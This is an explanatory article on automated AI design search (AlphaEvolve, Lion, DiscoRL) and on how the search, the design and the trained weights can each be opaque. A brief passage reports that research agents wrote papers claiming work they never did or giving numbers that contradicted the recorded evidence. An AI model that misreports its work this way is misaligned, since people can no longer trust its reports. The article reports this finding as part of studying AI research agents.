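# Opacity of AI design processes versus opacity of trained weights

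## How AI systems search for new AI designs, and why trained weights are hard to read

Automated AI design is the use of AI systems to find better ways of building AI systems. A neural network's design includes its architecture (how its layers connect), the loss function that scores its mistakes during training, the optimizer that adjusts the network to reduce them, and the training recipe (all the choices that govern a training run, such as the data mixture and schedule). It also includes heuristics, which are short rules in code that settle routine choices. Training then sets the network's weights, the numbers it uses to turn inputs into outputs. For most of the field's history, people wrote the designs and used computers to find the weights. Computers now search for designs too, usually with a language model that proposes new ones by editing code.

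### Weights and how training sets them

A neural network is a long calculation. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function to the next layer. The largest language models hold trillions of weights, and nobody picks their values. Training starts from random numbers. The loss function measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones, for instance how little probability a language model gave to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

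w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the slope is 0.2 and the learning rate 0.01, the weight falls by 0.002. The optimizer is the rule for turning slopes into steps, and a training run applies it repeatedly on fresh batches of data.

This procedure produces no explanation of the weights. Each step shows only that a certain change should lower the loss on one batch. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, whereas no programmer wrote whatever makes a language model choose one phrase over another.

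Weight opacity is the lack of a useful explanation of what a trained network's parameters compute and why they produce its outputs. Such an explanation would have to be far shorter than the calculation itself and still let someone predict what the network will do with inputs that nobody has tried. Publishing the weights does not provide one. Anyone who downloads them can read every number and recompute every output exactly, but a single weight means nothing alone because its effect depends on all the other weights that its signal passes through. The numbers also aren't unique. If an engineer swaps two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, the file changes but the network still computes the same function. The neurons in a layer of 1,000 can be ordered in 1,000 factorial ways, a number more than 2,500 digits long.

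### The state of interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to make trained weights less opaque by taking networks apart. Anthropic's team long sought a complete account of how a network's interpretable components interact to produce its behavior, but this has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team had shifted its priorities toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have worked better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

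Lindsey's reasons for the shift are largely practical. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning catch less. Anthropic also needs to trace the causes of particular incidents, including cyber exploits its models directed at real systems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

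Some researchers think the field gave up on the full goal too early. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern language models have a job that a person can state. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights, about 90% of the units examined had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. By contrast, an automated project at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

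Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. Even with a correct label for every neuron, it would take further work to explain why the neurons together produced a particular answer. Still, if the result holds up, weights are much less opaque than most of the field has assumed.

### One turn of a design search

Gradient descent rarely works on designs directly. Moving a weight from 0.31 to 0.32 changes the loss smoothly, but the code of one optimizer can't be changed smoothly into the code of another. Instead, an automated loop called a search process proposes, scores and selects candidate designs.

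Two systems from Google DeepMind established the approach. FunSearch, from 2023, evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. Each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, and the search drew millions of samples from small language models. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models. Each evaluation can run for hours on many specialized chips in parallel. This longer evaluation matters most for AI design, because scoring one candidate may require training and testing a complete model. In that case, gradient descent runs inside the search, once for each candidate.

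*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-stage loop that all existing systems of this kind share. Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a small image classifier.

1. **Population.** A database holds every candidate program so far, with its scores. In the example, one program classifies 79.6% of images correctly and another 86.2%.
2. **Parent selection.** The system picks a program to improve, by a random draw that favors high scores. Here it picks the program at 86.2% and places the weaker one in the prompt as an earlier attempt.
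3. **Code edit.** A language model, the proposer, receives both programs and an instruction to suggest an improvement. Its output opens with a short rationale, that more capacity and more regularization (a restraint on overfitting) should help the network with unseen images. Two edits follow. One extends the network from three blocks of layers to six, and the other replaces the optimizer Adam with a close relative, AdamW.
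4. **Evaluation.** The system applies the edits, and the evaluator, a program that gives each candidate its score, runs the result.

The new program then goes into the database with its score, where it can become a parent. Many systems split the population into islands that evolve separately for a while, which keeps the candidates varied. Some prompts ask the language model to combine two parents. AlphaEvolve can also test candidates on easy cases first and drop the failures before running cases that need more computation.

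People still supply several parts of the search. They write the starting program, which can be as crude as a set of one-line functions that return constants. They mark the blocks of code that the system may change, and the rest stays fixed. This choice largely determines the search space, the set of designs that the search can express and reach. They write the evaluator, a function that gives each program one or more scores, with higher scores counting as better. They also set the budget as a time limit, a target score or a maximum number of candidates. Novikov and colleagues describe this division of labor as the human defining the "What?" and AlphaEvolve working out the "How?"

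Once a run begins, the loop can continue without human involvement. Liang and colleagues found that experts had few ways to follow or redirect it, even though it leaves a search trace, a record of candidates, scores and stated reasons.

### What the searches look for

The same loop can improve almost any part of an AI system that engineers express as code and can score automatically.

Architecture is the oldest target of automated AI design, and researchers were automating the choice of layers and connections well before language models could write useful code. Liang and colleagues list new activation functions, the simple functions that neurons apply to the weighted sums of their inputs, among the more recent results.

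The best-known optimizer found by automated search is Lion, which Google researchers published in 2023. They used an evolutionary search over short programs, with random mutations instead of edits written by a language model. Lion takes the direction of each weight's step from the sign of an averaged slope and ignores the slope's size. In 2024, Sakana AI and its university partners had a language model propose loss functions for tuning other language models to human preferences, and published one of the best as DiscoPOP.

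A kernel is the low-level code that carries out an operation such as matrix multiplication on a particular chip. Kernels suit automated search because their speed and correctness are easy to check. AlphaEvolve optimized matrix-multiplication kernels that Google uses to train language models, which sped up the training of the model that AlphaEvolve runs on.

Training recipes are harder. Clark's *Automating AI Research* discusses PostTrainBench, a test in which an AI agent must train a small language model further to raise its score on a given benchmark. By April 2026 the best agents reached 25 to 28%, while versions tuned by the models' own developers reached 51%. On the narrower job of making a small training program run as fast as possible, Anthropic's models went from a 2.9-fold speedup in May 2025 to a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. Clark notes that a human researcher would need four to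 eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

### How far this is in use

Companies already use the results of AI design search in their own work. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, Google regularly uses the AlphaEvolve system in designing the next generation of TPUs, its own AI chips. In two days, the system also found better cache replacement policies, the rules for what a computer keeps in fast memory, which had previously taken people months. It refined a heuristic for Spanner, Google's database, which cut the excess data written to storage by 20%. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models (the architecture behind most language models) and improve the model's quality. The developer selected these successes, and most concern the infrastructure around AI models.

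AI agents at the leading laboratories do much more than run evolutionary loops. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report subtitled "The view inside OpenAI", reported that the research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimated that agents finished 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the gain may come from better choices about what to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) notes. Success also varies widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that agents failed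 75% of complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that serves a finished model to users.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development in which its model Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that no task Anthropic measured ran with full autonomy, and that Claude itself supplied the ratings.

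Some outside evidence also comes from the evaluation group METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, and that its estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

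Agents have done less well at original research. The research group Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether an agent can invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that it has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts achieved 15% of its gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. One comparison technique is weak evidence for a general conclusion, but *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) found something similar across several sciences. Nine agents wrote 135 follow-up papers to real research, and none met all the conditions that the scientists had set. Of these papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers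 that contradicted the recorded evidence.

Agents do far better when people give them the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared how well models and 24 human experts chose experiments for eight fixed research problems. The strongest model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each problem, though with eight tasks the uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The two results are consistent because AI systems are weaker at inventing a research direction and strong at improving a design once people have fixed the goal and how to score it, as they do in a design search.

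These searches produce designs as code or circuit diagrams, which an engineer can read, whereas nobody can read a trillion weights. Reading a design does not always explain why it is good. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, described one of AlphaEvolve's circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPU. If people can read a design, does it matter that they cannot follow the search that found it?

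## Three separate things that can be opaque: the search, the design and the weights

Whether it matters that people cannot follow a search depends on what they are trying to understand. An AI system of this kind comes out of two procedures. A search produces a design, and training turns the design into weights. Written as two maps, or functions from inputs to an output, the chain looks like this:

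design = Search(space, evaluator, proposer, budget, seed)

weights = Train(design, data, seed)

Each procedure has its own seed, a number that fixes its random choices. Changing the scoring program or the language model, or computing for one more day, can lead the search to a different design, and training that design produces different weights.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) makes this exact for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. There, a design is an update rule f. At step t of training, the rule takes the agent's weights θ, any auxiliary state ξ that the rule itself introduces, and the experience D gathered so far, and returns a change to the weights:

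f(θ_t, ξ_t, D_t) = Δθ_t

The search space contains every executable rule of this form that leaves the agent with valid weights. The search picks one of these rules, each of which is a program, and training then applies it repeatedly to change the agent's weights, which are a list of numbers.

Process opacity means that people cannot explain how a search arrived at a design or why it kept that design over others. Design opacity means that they cannot explain why the design works, even when they can read its code. Weight opacity, described earlier, means that they cannot explain why the trained network works, even when they can inspect its weights.

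The search, the design and the weights can each be opaque without the others. Suppose a search for a way to fit a straight line to some data points returns plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, and the engineer has deleted the log. Only the search is opaque here, because nobody can say what else it tried or why it settled on 0.01 and not 0.02. Textbooks explain the design, and anyone can interpret the model's two weights, which are the line's slope and its height.

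Suppose a program fits the line with each of 50 update rules from a fixed list and keeps the fastest rule. Anyone can follow that search and read the fitted line, so if the winning rule contains an extra term that nobody can explain, only the design is opaque. Now suppose a search compares two learning rates for a large image classifier and rejects the higher one because training with it never settled. The search is easy to follow, and the design is easy to explain because steps that are too long overshoot. Only the weights are opaque, since there are millions of them and nobody can interpret them.

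### Designs that are themselves networks

The line between designs and weights blurs when a search produces a neural network to serve as the design. The best-known case is DiscoRL, which Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) presented in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. People normally write the formula that turns an agent's experience into changes to its weights, but in DiscoRL a network replaces that formula. *GREMLIN* (2026) describes how this network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs the targets the agent learns toward. As Lehman (2025) explains in *AI that develops its own algorithms*, the researchers let a population of agents learn under the network, used their collective experience to improve it, and repeated the process. The released version, Disco103, came from 103 games. It is a file of numbers, so explaining this design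 poses the same kind of problem as explaining any trained network.

A search yields a readable design only if its search space consists of readable code. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared five ways of finding such algorithms and rated how interpretable the results were, based on their own impressions. They rated code from a language model good and neural networks bad. One of the networks, LPG, has about 200,000 parameters. Formulas that a second search had fitted to a network's behavior came out in between, because they tended to contain many constants that obscured what the formula did. But the language model failed to write a working feed-forward version of OPEN, an optimizer that takes about 20 inputs, and the researchers concluded that networks were practically the only way to use so many. They used o3-mini,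 a model from early 2025, so newer models may do better.

### What philosophers mean by opacity

Philosophers were writing about opaque computation before deep learning became common in science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is *essentially* opaque if human limits make knowing them all impossible. What counts as relevant varies; for example, one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down.

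This definition covers any process, including a design search, and makes process opacity relative to a person. A search may be opaque to a company that downloads the resulting optimizer but much less opaque to the engineers who have the search trace. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people's purposes matter as well. Someone who wants a faster kernel may only need to know that the evaluator checked the kernel's output for errors, while a person about to spend millions of dollars training a model with a new optimizer may want to know which alternatives the search rejected.

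A person can, in principle, read every candidate that a design search tested. The search that found the optimizer Lion evaluated 30,000 functions for a single seed, according to Goldie and colleagues. Reading them at one minute each would take 500 hours. Searches with language models often test far fewer candidates, but the model that proposes them is itself a trained network. Someone who reads every edit it made still cannot tell what in its weights led from the prompt to that edit, so this part of the search is opaque for the same reason that weights are.

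Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. A person can have any of them without the others. For example, physicists who send telescopes up on balloons may understand their software perfectly and still collect corrupted data, because cosmic rays flip bits in the hardware.

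Creel's scheme extends easily to design search, partly because it already covers programs that evolve by mutation and selection. Such programs can be so long and unintuitive that people know only what class of algorithm they belong to. Creel also notes that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides learning and the one that the system learns, and encourages others to subdivide the scheme. A design search adds another algorithm, the search procedure itself. Run transparency matters for the search too, because an evaluator that times kernels on a machine that happens to be busy may rank the wrong one first, and reading the search's code would not reveal this.

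None of Creel's three kinds quite captures design opacity, though. An engineer can know which algorithm a ten-line optimizer carries out, how the code does it and what happened on every run, and still not know why it trains better networks than other optimizers do. The philosopher Eric Winsberg comes closer when he says that the people who make and use climate models do not always fully understand which features account for the models' successes and failures (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026).

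Boge distinguishes how a neural network learns from what it learns, and calls the gaps in our understanding of each how-opacity and what-opacity. Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) makes a similar distinction. A network is training-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, how its parameters resulted from the training data, and inference-opaque when they cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. Søgaard argues that size alone is enough to make a network inference-opaque. Training-opacity comes from learning in small batches whose order affects the result, so even a network with two parameters can have it.

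How-opacity and training-opacity both describe the second map, from a design to weights, and neither was meant for a search over designs. The reasoning behind training-opacity still applies to an evolutionary search, because each candidate builds on earlier ones and so the order of events shapes the outcome. A logged search is less opaque in this respect than most training runs, because the log preserves an order that, as Søgaard notes, training does not store or later deletes. Inference-opacity applies less well. Søgaard suspects that no small model is inference-opaque, and a short optimizer is small, so people can work out what it will do to any given weight, though they may still have no idea why that helps.

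The newest account is the closest to design search. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, define learning opacity as a lack of understanding of how weights evolve during training and of the phenomena that appear along the way. Access is not the obstacle, because researchers have the code, the data and every intermediate weight. Stein and Raidl blame three properties of the process:

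- **Starting weights.** In an earlier experiment that they discuss, different ways of drawing the random starting weights changed the test error by up to 12%.
- **Feedback.** The update to each weight depends on all the others, and each update changes the conditions for the next.
- **Training data.** In another experiment, an alteration to one training image, too slight for people to see, flipped a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

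Stein and Raidl analyze only supervised training, where each example comes with the right answer, but they suspect that other learning algorithms could be analyzed similarly. A design search has a counterpart for each property. It begins from a starting program, uses successful candidates to help form the next prompt, and depends on the cases that the evaluator uses. It is unclear how much these properties matter for what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding, the ability to anticipate roughly what a process will do without running it. Goldie and colleagues' experiments offer a little evidence. When the language model started from the optimizer Adam, its best result closely resembled Adam. When it started from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, its results stayed close to PPO. The starting program strongly affected the results, but an engineer could have guessed how.

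### Whether training is already an opaque search

One could object that engineers have for years accepted weights without knowing how training reached them, so there is no reason to ask more of a design. Training is itself a search. Stein and Raidl describe the architecture as defining a class of possible networks, which training searches for the one with the lowest average loss on the training data. Like a design search, training starts from a partly arbitrary point and makes small changes guided by a score. Both can leave a complete record, which may not contain a reason for the result.

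An argument by Søgaard strengthens the objection. A network's random starting weights could, with a tiny probability, happen to equal the weights that another network reached after long training. The two networks would be identical, so they would be equally hard to interpret. The same must be true of designs. If a person and a search produce the same 20 lines of code, both copies are equally readable. An opaque process therefore makes the design itself no more opaque, and can only deprive people of evidence that might have helped them explain it.

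But a design search, unlike training, usually produces discrete code rather than a vector of parameters. This makes it easier to follow in one way, since every intermediate candidate is a program that someone can read. The reason for each step is less clear, however. In gradient descent, each step has a local justification, because the slope predicts that the change will lower the loss, whereas an edit to a program is a guess, tested by scoring the result. The space of possible designs can also be harder to survey. An architecture settles in advance which networks training can reach, and older design searches also worked in predefined spaces. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) contrasts those searches with systems that express ideas in ordinary language and test them by running code, for which the space of possible actions has no fixed bound. These differences don't apply to a design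 like LPG, whose parameters were themselves learned using gradients.

A design also shapes every model that anyone later trains with it. The search found the Disco103 rule in single-agent games, but *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) applies the released rule to agents that must cooperate with a teammate who is still learning. A flaw in the rule could affect all of these agents even though they share no weights. Weights also spread, since companies adapt one pretrained model for many uses, so this is a difference of degree. But a shared optimizer is harder to notice than shared weights, because the weights of models trained with it may have nothing obvious in common.

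A reviewer may well ask why an optimizer ignores the size of the slopes, but nobody expects a reason why a particular weight is 0.31. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes what people lose when software takes over choices that they would be expected to justify. In psychiatry, specialists help choose which features of a brain scan a model should use, such as the thickness of the cortex, and colleagues can check those choices against the standards of the field. When a network constructs its own features, it is hard to tell whether they reflect those standards. A design search similarly takes over choices that machine-learning researchers would otherwise make.

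Human designs often don't meet this expectation either. Stein and Raidl observe that researchers frequently guess at the settings of a training run and then adjust them by trial and error. If a person's only reason for a choice would have been that it scored well, little explanation is lost when a search makes that choice instead, but more is lost if people would have worked out a rationale for the design.

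A design search is no more mysterious than gradient descent, and it is often easier to follow. But it now makes choices that people used to make, and others could ask those people for their reasons.

### How the opacities compound

Substituting one map into the other shows how a choice made early in the chain reaches the finished model:

weights = Train(Search(space, evaluator, proposer, budget, seed₁), data, seed₂)

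Being able to read a training recipe is not enough to understand the training step that produces the weights. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimizer affects what kind of network comes out, though engineers often treat it as affecting only training speed. They trained a small network on three versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one after another, with the pixels scrambled differently in each version. They compared plain stochastic gradient descent, AdamW and Shampoo, starting from the same weights and tuning each optimizer separately. The network trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions, and its internal representations used fewer dimensions. In another test, a network learned the digits two at a time. Its accuracy on earlier pairs fell much more sharply with Adam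 than with Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not help.

These networks are tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues offer the tests as illustrations. Their explanation for the direction of the result is that Shampoo accounts for how a change in one weight affects the slope for another, so it should make fewer wasteful movements that overwrite earlier learning. A good theory of a design can thus support a rough forecast about the weights. Without such a theory, someone reading the optimizer's code would hardly have guessed that it affects forgetting, and even the theory is not enough to predict what a particular network will do with a particular input.

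The opacity of the search makes this worse when designs differ in ways that the evaluator does not measure. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) finds that in financial time series, where the signal is weak, the choice of optimizer can matter even when test losses are statistically indistinguishable, because the optimizer determines which of many nearly optimal functions the network learns. If a search scores optimizers by test loss alone and two candidates tie to within random noise, it keeps one of them by chance. Every model that engineers later train with that optimizer learns one kind of function when it could have learned another. Without the losing candidate's score, people examining the choice may not discover that it was due to chance.

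The proposer's own weights came from an earlier round of design and training, and AlphaEvolve has already sped up the training of the language model it runs on. As this continues, the opacity of one generation's weights becomes part of the opacity of the process that produces the next generation.

This compounding has limits. An unexplained search leaves more questions open about a model, but it does not make the weights harder to read than if a person had written the same recipe. Explaining a later stage can also make questions about earlier ones less pressing. If researchers could fully explain a network's weights, they could predict its behavior without knowing why its optimizer worked or how a search found that optimizer. Some philosophers go further and hold that a good track record can justify trust without any explanation, a position Doboszewski and Elder discuss as computational reliabilism.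 But while weights remain hard to read, people rely partly on knowing how someone made a model and why, and an opaque search takes away some of that knowledge.

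## Designs that arrive without reasons

A design rationale records the reasons for a design, including the alternatives the designers rejected, the assumptions they made and the conditions under which they expect the design to fail. Suppose a training recipe raises the learning rate slowly over the first 10,000 steps. If the only recorded reason is that this setting scored best, an engineer who wants to train a model ten times larger has little basis for choosing a new setting. If the record also shows that the designers tried 2,000 steps and the largest models became unstable, the engineer knows what could go wrong and which way to adjust.

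A person who designs a recipe usually has at least some of these reasons, but an automated search can produce a recipe without any of them because it only has to compare scores.

### What people use a rationale for

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which Naur calls a theory, and that the code is secondary. Programmers who have the theory can justify each part of the program, explain how it relates to the outside world, and see how best to change the program when people need something new from it.

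Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and advice from the original group. They still proposed several major changes that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documents. Their patches would have destroyed the structure that made the compiler simple and powerful. The original programmers saw this instantly and found easy solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over without the original group's advice, and after about ten years the structure was still visible but no longer useful.

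Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps producing useful results. He thought a new team could not recover the theory from documents alone, and would usually do better to throw away the code and start again. A couple of cases from experience can't establish so strong a claim, and a ten-line optimizer is much easier to understand than a compiler. But the example suggests a practical test of whether people have a design's rationale: whether they can tell a change that fits the design from one that will damage it. A design fresh from a search works, but as with a program whose team has left, there may be nobody who knows how to change it safely.

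However, the reasons people give for their designs are often less genuine than they look. *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) argues that nobody has ever derived a software system step by step from its requirements. Customers don't know exactly what they want, designers learn important facts halfway through, and some pick a design because they want to try out a favorite idea. Textbook derivations show what the author wishes had happened. Parnas and Clements still advised designers to write the documents that a rational process would have produced. Mathematicians similarly publish a polished proof in place of their first, tortured one, since readers care whether the theorem is true, not how someone found it.

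Parnas and Clements recommended more than writing down reasons afterwards, which weakens the objection that it is unfair to demand more of a search. Their designers use the documents throughout the work, and no decision counts until it is in them, which gives the team a chance to notice a choice that nobody can justify. The designers also record every alternative they rejected, why they considered it and why they dropped it. Parnas and Clements reported that testers were still using one of their requirements documents, for the A-7E aircraft's software, many years after the software went into service.

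### How a search found Lion

The optimizer Lion began with no rationale at all and acquired one later. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, published a rule that fits on three lines:

c_t = β₁ · m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) · g_t

w_t = w_(t−1) − η · [sign(c_t) + λ · w_(t−1)]

m_t = β₂ · m_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) · g_t

As before, w is a weight and η is the learning rate, while g is the latest slope. The momentum m is a running average of past slopes. The constants β₁ and β₂, normally 0.9 and 0.99, set how much the past counts, and λ sets the weight decay, which steadily pulls the weight toward zero. Suppose the momentum is 0.5 and the latest slope is −2. Then c is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.25. Its sign is +1, so apart from the decay the weight falls by exactly η, as it would if c were 25.

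The evolutionary search behind this rule started with AdamW, the standard optimizer for large models, and built its programs from about 45 mathematical functions. It kept 1,000 programs at a time. It repeatedly drew two at random, copied the better one and made a random edit to the copy, with no reason behind any edit. Each edit inserted a line, deleted a line or changed one argument. The edited copy then replaced the oldest program. Each run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, and the whole effort would have taken a single chip about 3,000 days, though the work was spread over many chips.

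The winning program had 21 lines of arithmetic, some of them pointless. One line computed the sign of a variable, and the next overwrote the result with the variable minus itself, which no later line used. Software removed the lines that had no effect on the output, leaving 12. The researchers simplified the rest by hand:

- They removed a hyperbolic cosine because the next training step overwrote its result.
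- They removed an arcsine and a limit on the size of the slopes because training went just as well without them.
- They replaced three lines, which squared a number, took the square root and divided by it, with the sign function.
- They merged two averaging steps into one.

The raw constants in the merger, 0.9 and 1.109, multiply to about 0.998, which Chen and colleagues treated as 0.99. This changed the optimizer noticeably, because momentum now averages slopes over roughly the last 100 steps instead of roughly the last 500. For language models they lowered the constant again, to 0.98, because they found that a shorter memory made training more stable. The published Lion is therefore partly a human design, and people had reasons for some of it.

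The researchers chose Lion over the search's other discoveries because it was simple, used little memory and scored well on larger tasks. They then suggested that Lion works well because taking the sign adds noise to the updates, which discourages overfitting. As evidence, they reported that an image classifier trained with Lion fit its training images less closely than one trained with AdamW but classified more new images correctly (77.4% against 75.5%). Their tests also showed that Lion helps little in some cases, such as with batches of fewer than 64 examples or with some very large, high-quality datasets.

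### What later theory found in Lion

Google was already using Lion to train a model for search advertising before anyone knew what problem the rule solved. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, As Lyapunov Predicts*, a paper that a team at the University of Texas at Austin first posted in October 2023, noted that Lion had no theoretical guarantee because it came from a random search. They then showed that it solves a familiar kind of problem:

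minimize L(w), subject to |w_i| ≤ 1/λ for every weight w_i

The limit follows from the second line of the update rule. The sign term is never larger than 1, so when a weight exceeds 1/λ, the decay term λw is larger than the sign term and the weight shrinks, whatever the slopes are. With λ = 10, the limit is 0.1. When the Texas team trained an image classifier with this setting, all its weights were within the limit after about 200 steps.

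It was harder to show that Lion makes progress once the weights are inside the limits, because the loss can go up along the way. The team found a quantity that never rises, at least in an idealized version of Lion with infinitely small steps. In the notation above, it is

H = L(w) + k · Σ (|m_i| + λ · m_i · w_i)

where k is a constant that is not negative. Inside the limits, λw_i lies between −1 and 1, so the sum can't be negative either. It works like stored energy, in that the loss can rise only if the sum falls by at least as much. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. The team found this one by working backwards from inequalities they already knew, with some guesswork.

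This result gives engineers a different reason for choosing λ. The Google researchers had advised giving Lion a smaller learning rate and a larger λ than AdamW, to keep the product of the two about the same. In one image experiment, they used η = 0.001 and λ = 1 for AdamW, and η = 0.0001 and λ = 10 for Lion. According to the Texas analysis, the product sets only how fast the weights come within the limits, while λ alone sets the limits. The Lion run therefore confined its weights to between −0.1 and 0.1. If the best solution lies outside the limits, Lion can't reach it, and an engineer who only keeps the product constant wouldn't know to check for this. The Texas team illustrated the problem with a function of two variables whose lowest point is at (1.5, 0). With λ = 0.5 the variables can go up to 2, so Lion finds the lowest point, but with λ = 1.5 they stop at 0.67.

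The explanation also passes Naur's test, because people have used it to change the design. The Texas team showed that replacing the sign function with other functions produces optimizers that obey different limits. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) applies their framework to Muon, a newer optimizer that limits how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector. *Lions and Muons* (2025) identifies Lion and Muon with weight decay as versions of Frank-Wolfe, a much older method for minimizing a function within limits. *LionMuon* (2026) combines the two in an optimizer that alternates between Muon's tighter limits and Lion's looser ones.

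### Whether a rationale can come afterwards

For many purposes, a later rationale is as good as an original one. A proof about Lion is equally valid whether someone wrote it before or after the search, and the same is true of the polished proofs that Parnas and Clements described. The Texas theory also makes testable predictions, such as where the weights will end up, so it does more than make a successful program look respectable.

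But the theory doesn't explain why the search selected Lion. It identifies the problem that Lion solves, whereas the search chose Lion for its accuracy on small training tasks. The limits on the weights or the noise from the sign function may have helped. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) offers another reason. Slopes computed from small batches are occasionally enormous, and if an optimizer ignores their size, one unusual batch can't change the weights much. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has established how much each contributed.

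The guarantees don't cover everything engineers do with Lion, either. The heavy-tailed result requires λ to be at most (1 − 2^(−1/T))/η, where T is the number of training steps and η is the learning rate. The Google image experiment ran for about 90,000 steps. If the learning rate had stayed at its peak, the limit would have been about 0.08, but the researchers used a λ of 10. An earlier guarantee, in *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025), has a slightly stricter limit.

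A theory of the winning program also doesn't cover the alternatives the search rejected, so an engineer can't use it to find out whether the search tried a version of Lion without weight decay, or how close the runner-up came. Parnas and Clements thought this information important enough to record for every decision. Theorists can't deduce it from the finished program, so someone would have to recover it from the search trace, if the trace still exists.

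Explaining Lion's three lines took at least half a dozen papers over three years. Lion received this attention because it was famous and, as *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) notes, compact enough to analyze easily. No theorist will ever study most of the designs that a company's searches produce, and the company may use them long before anyone explains them. Some researchers therefore try to establish part of the rationale in advance. *OPTScientist* (2026) warns that unrestricted code search produces programs that are hard to audit, so its agents write optimizers in a small language in which every stored quantity has a declared type and every operation has a defined meaning. This makes clear what each part does, but not why the search selected it.

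### Reasons that the proposer gives

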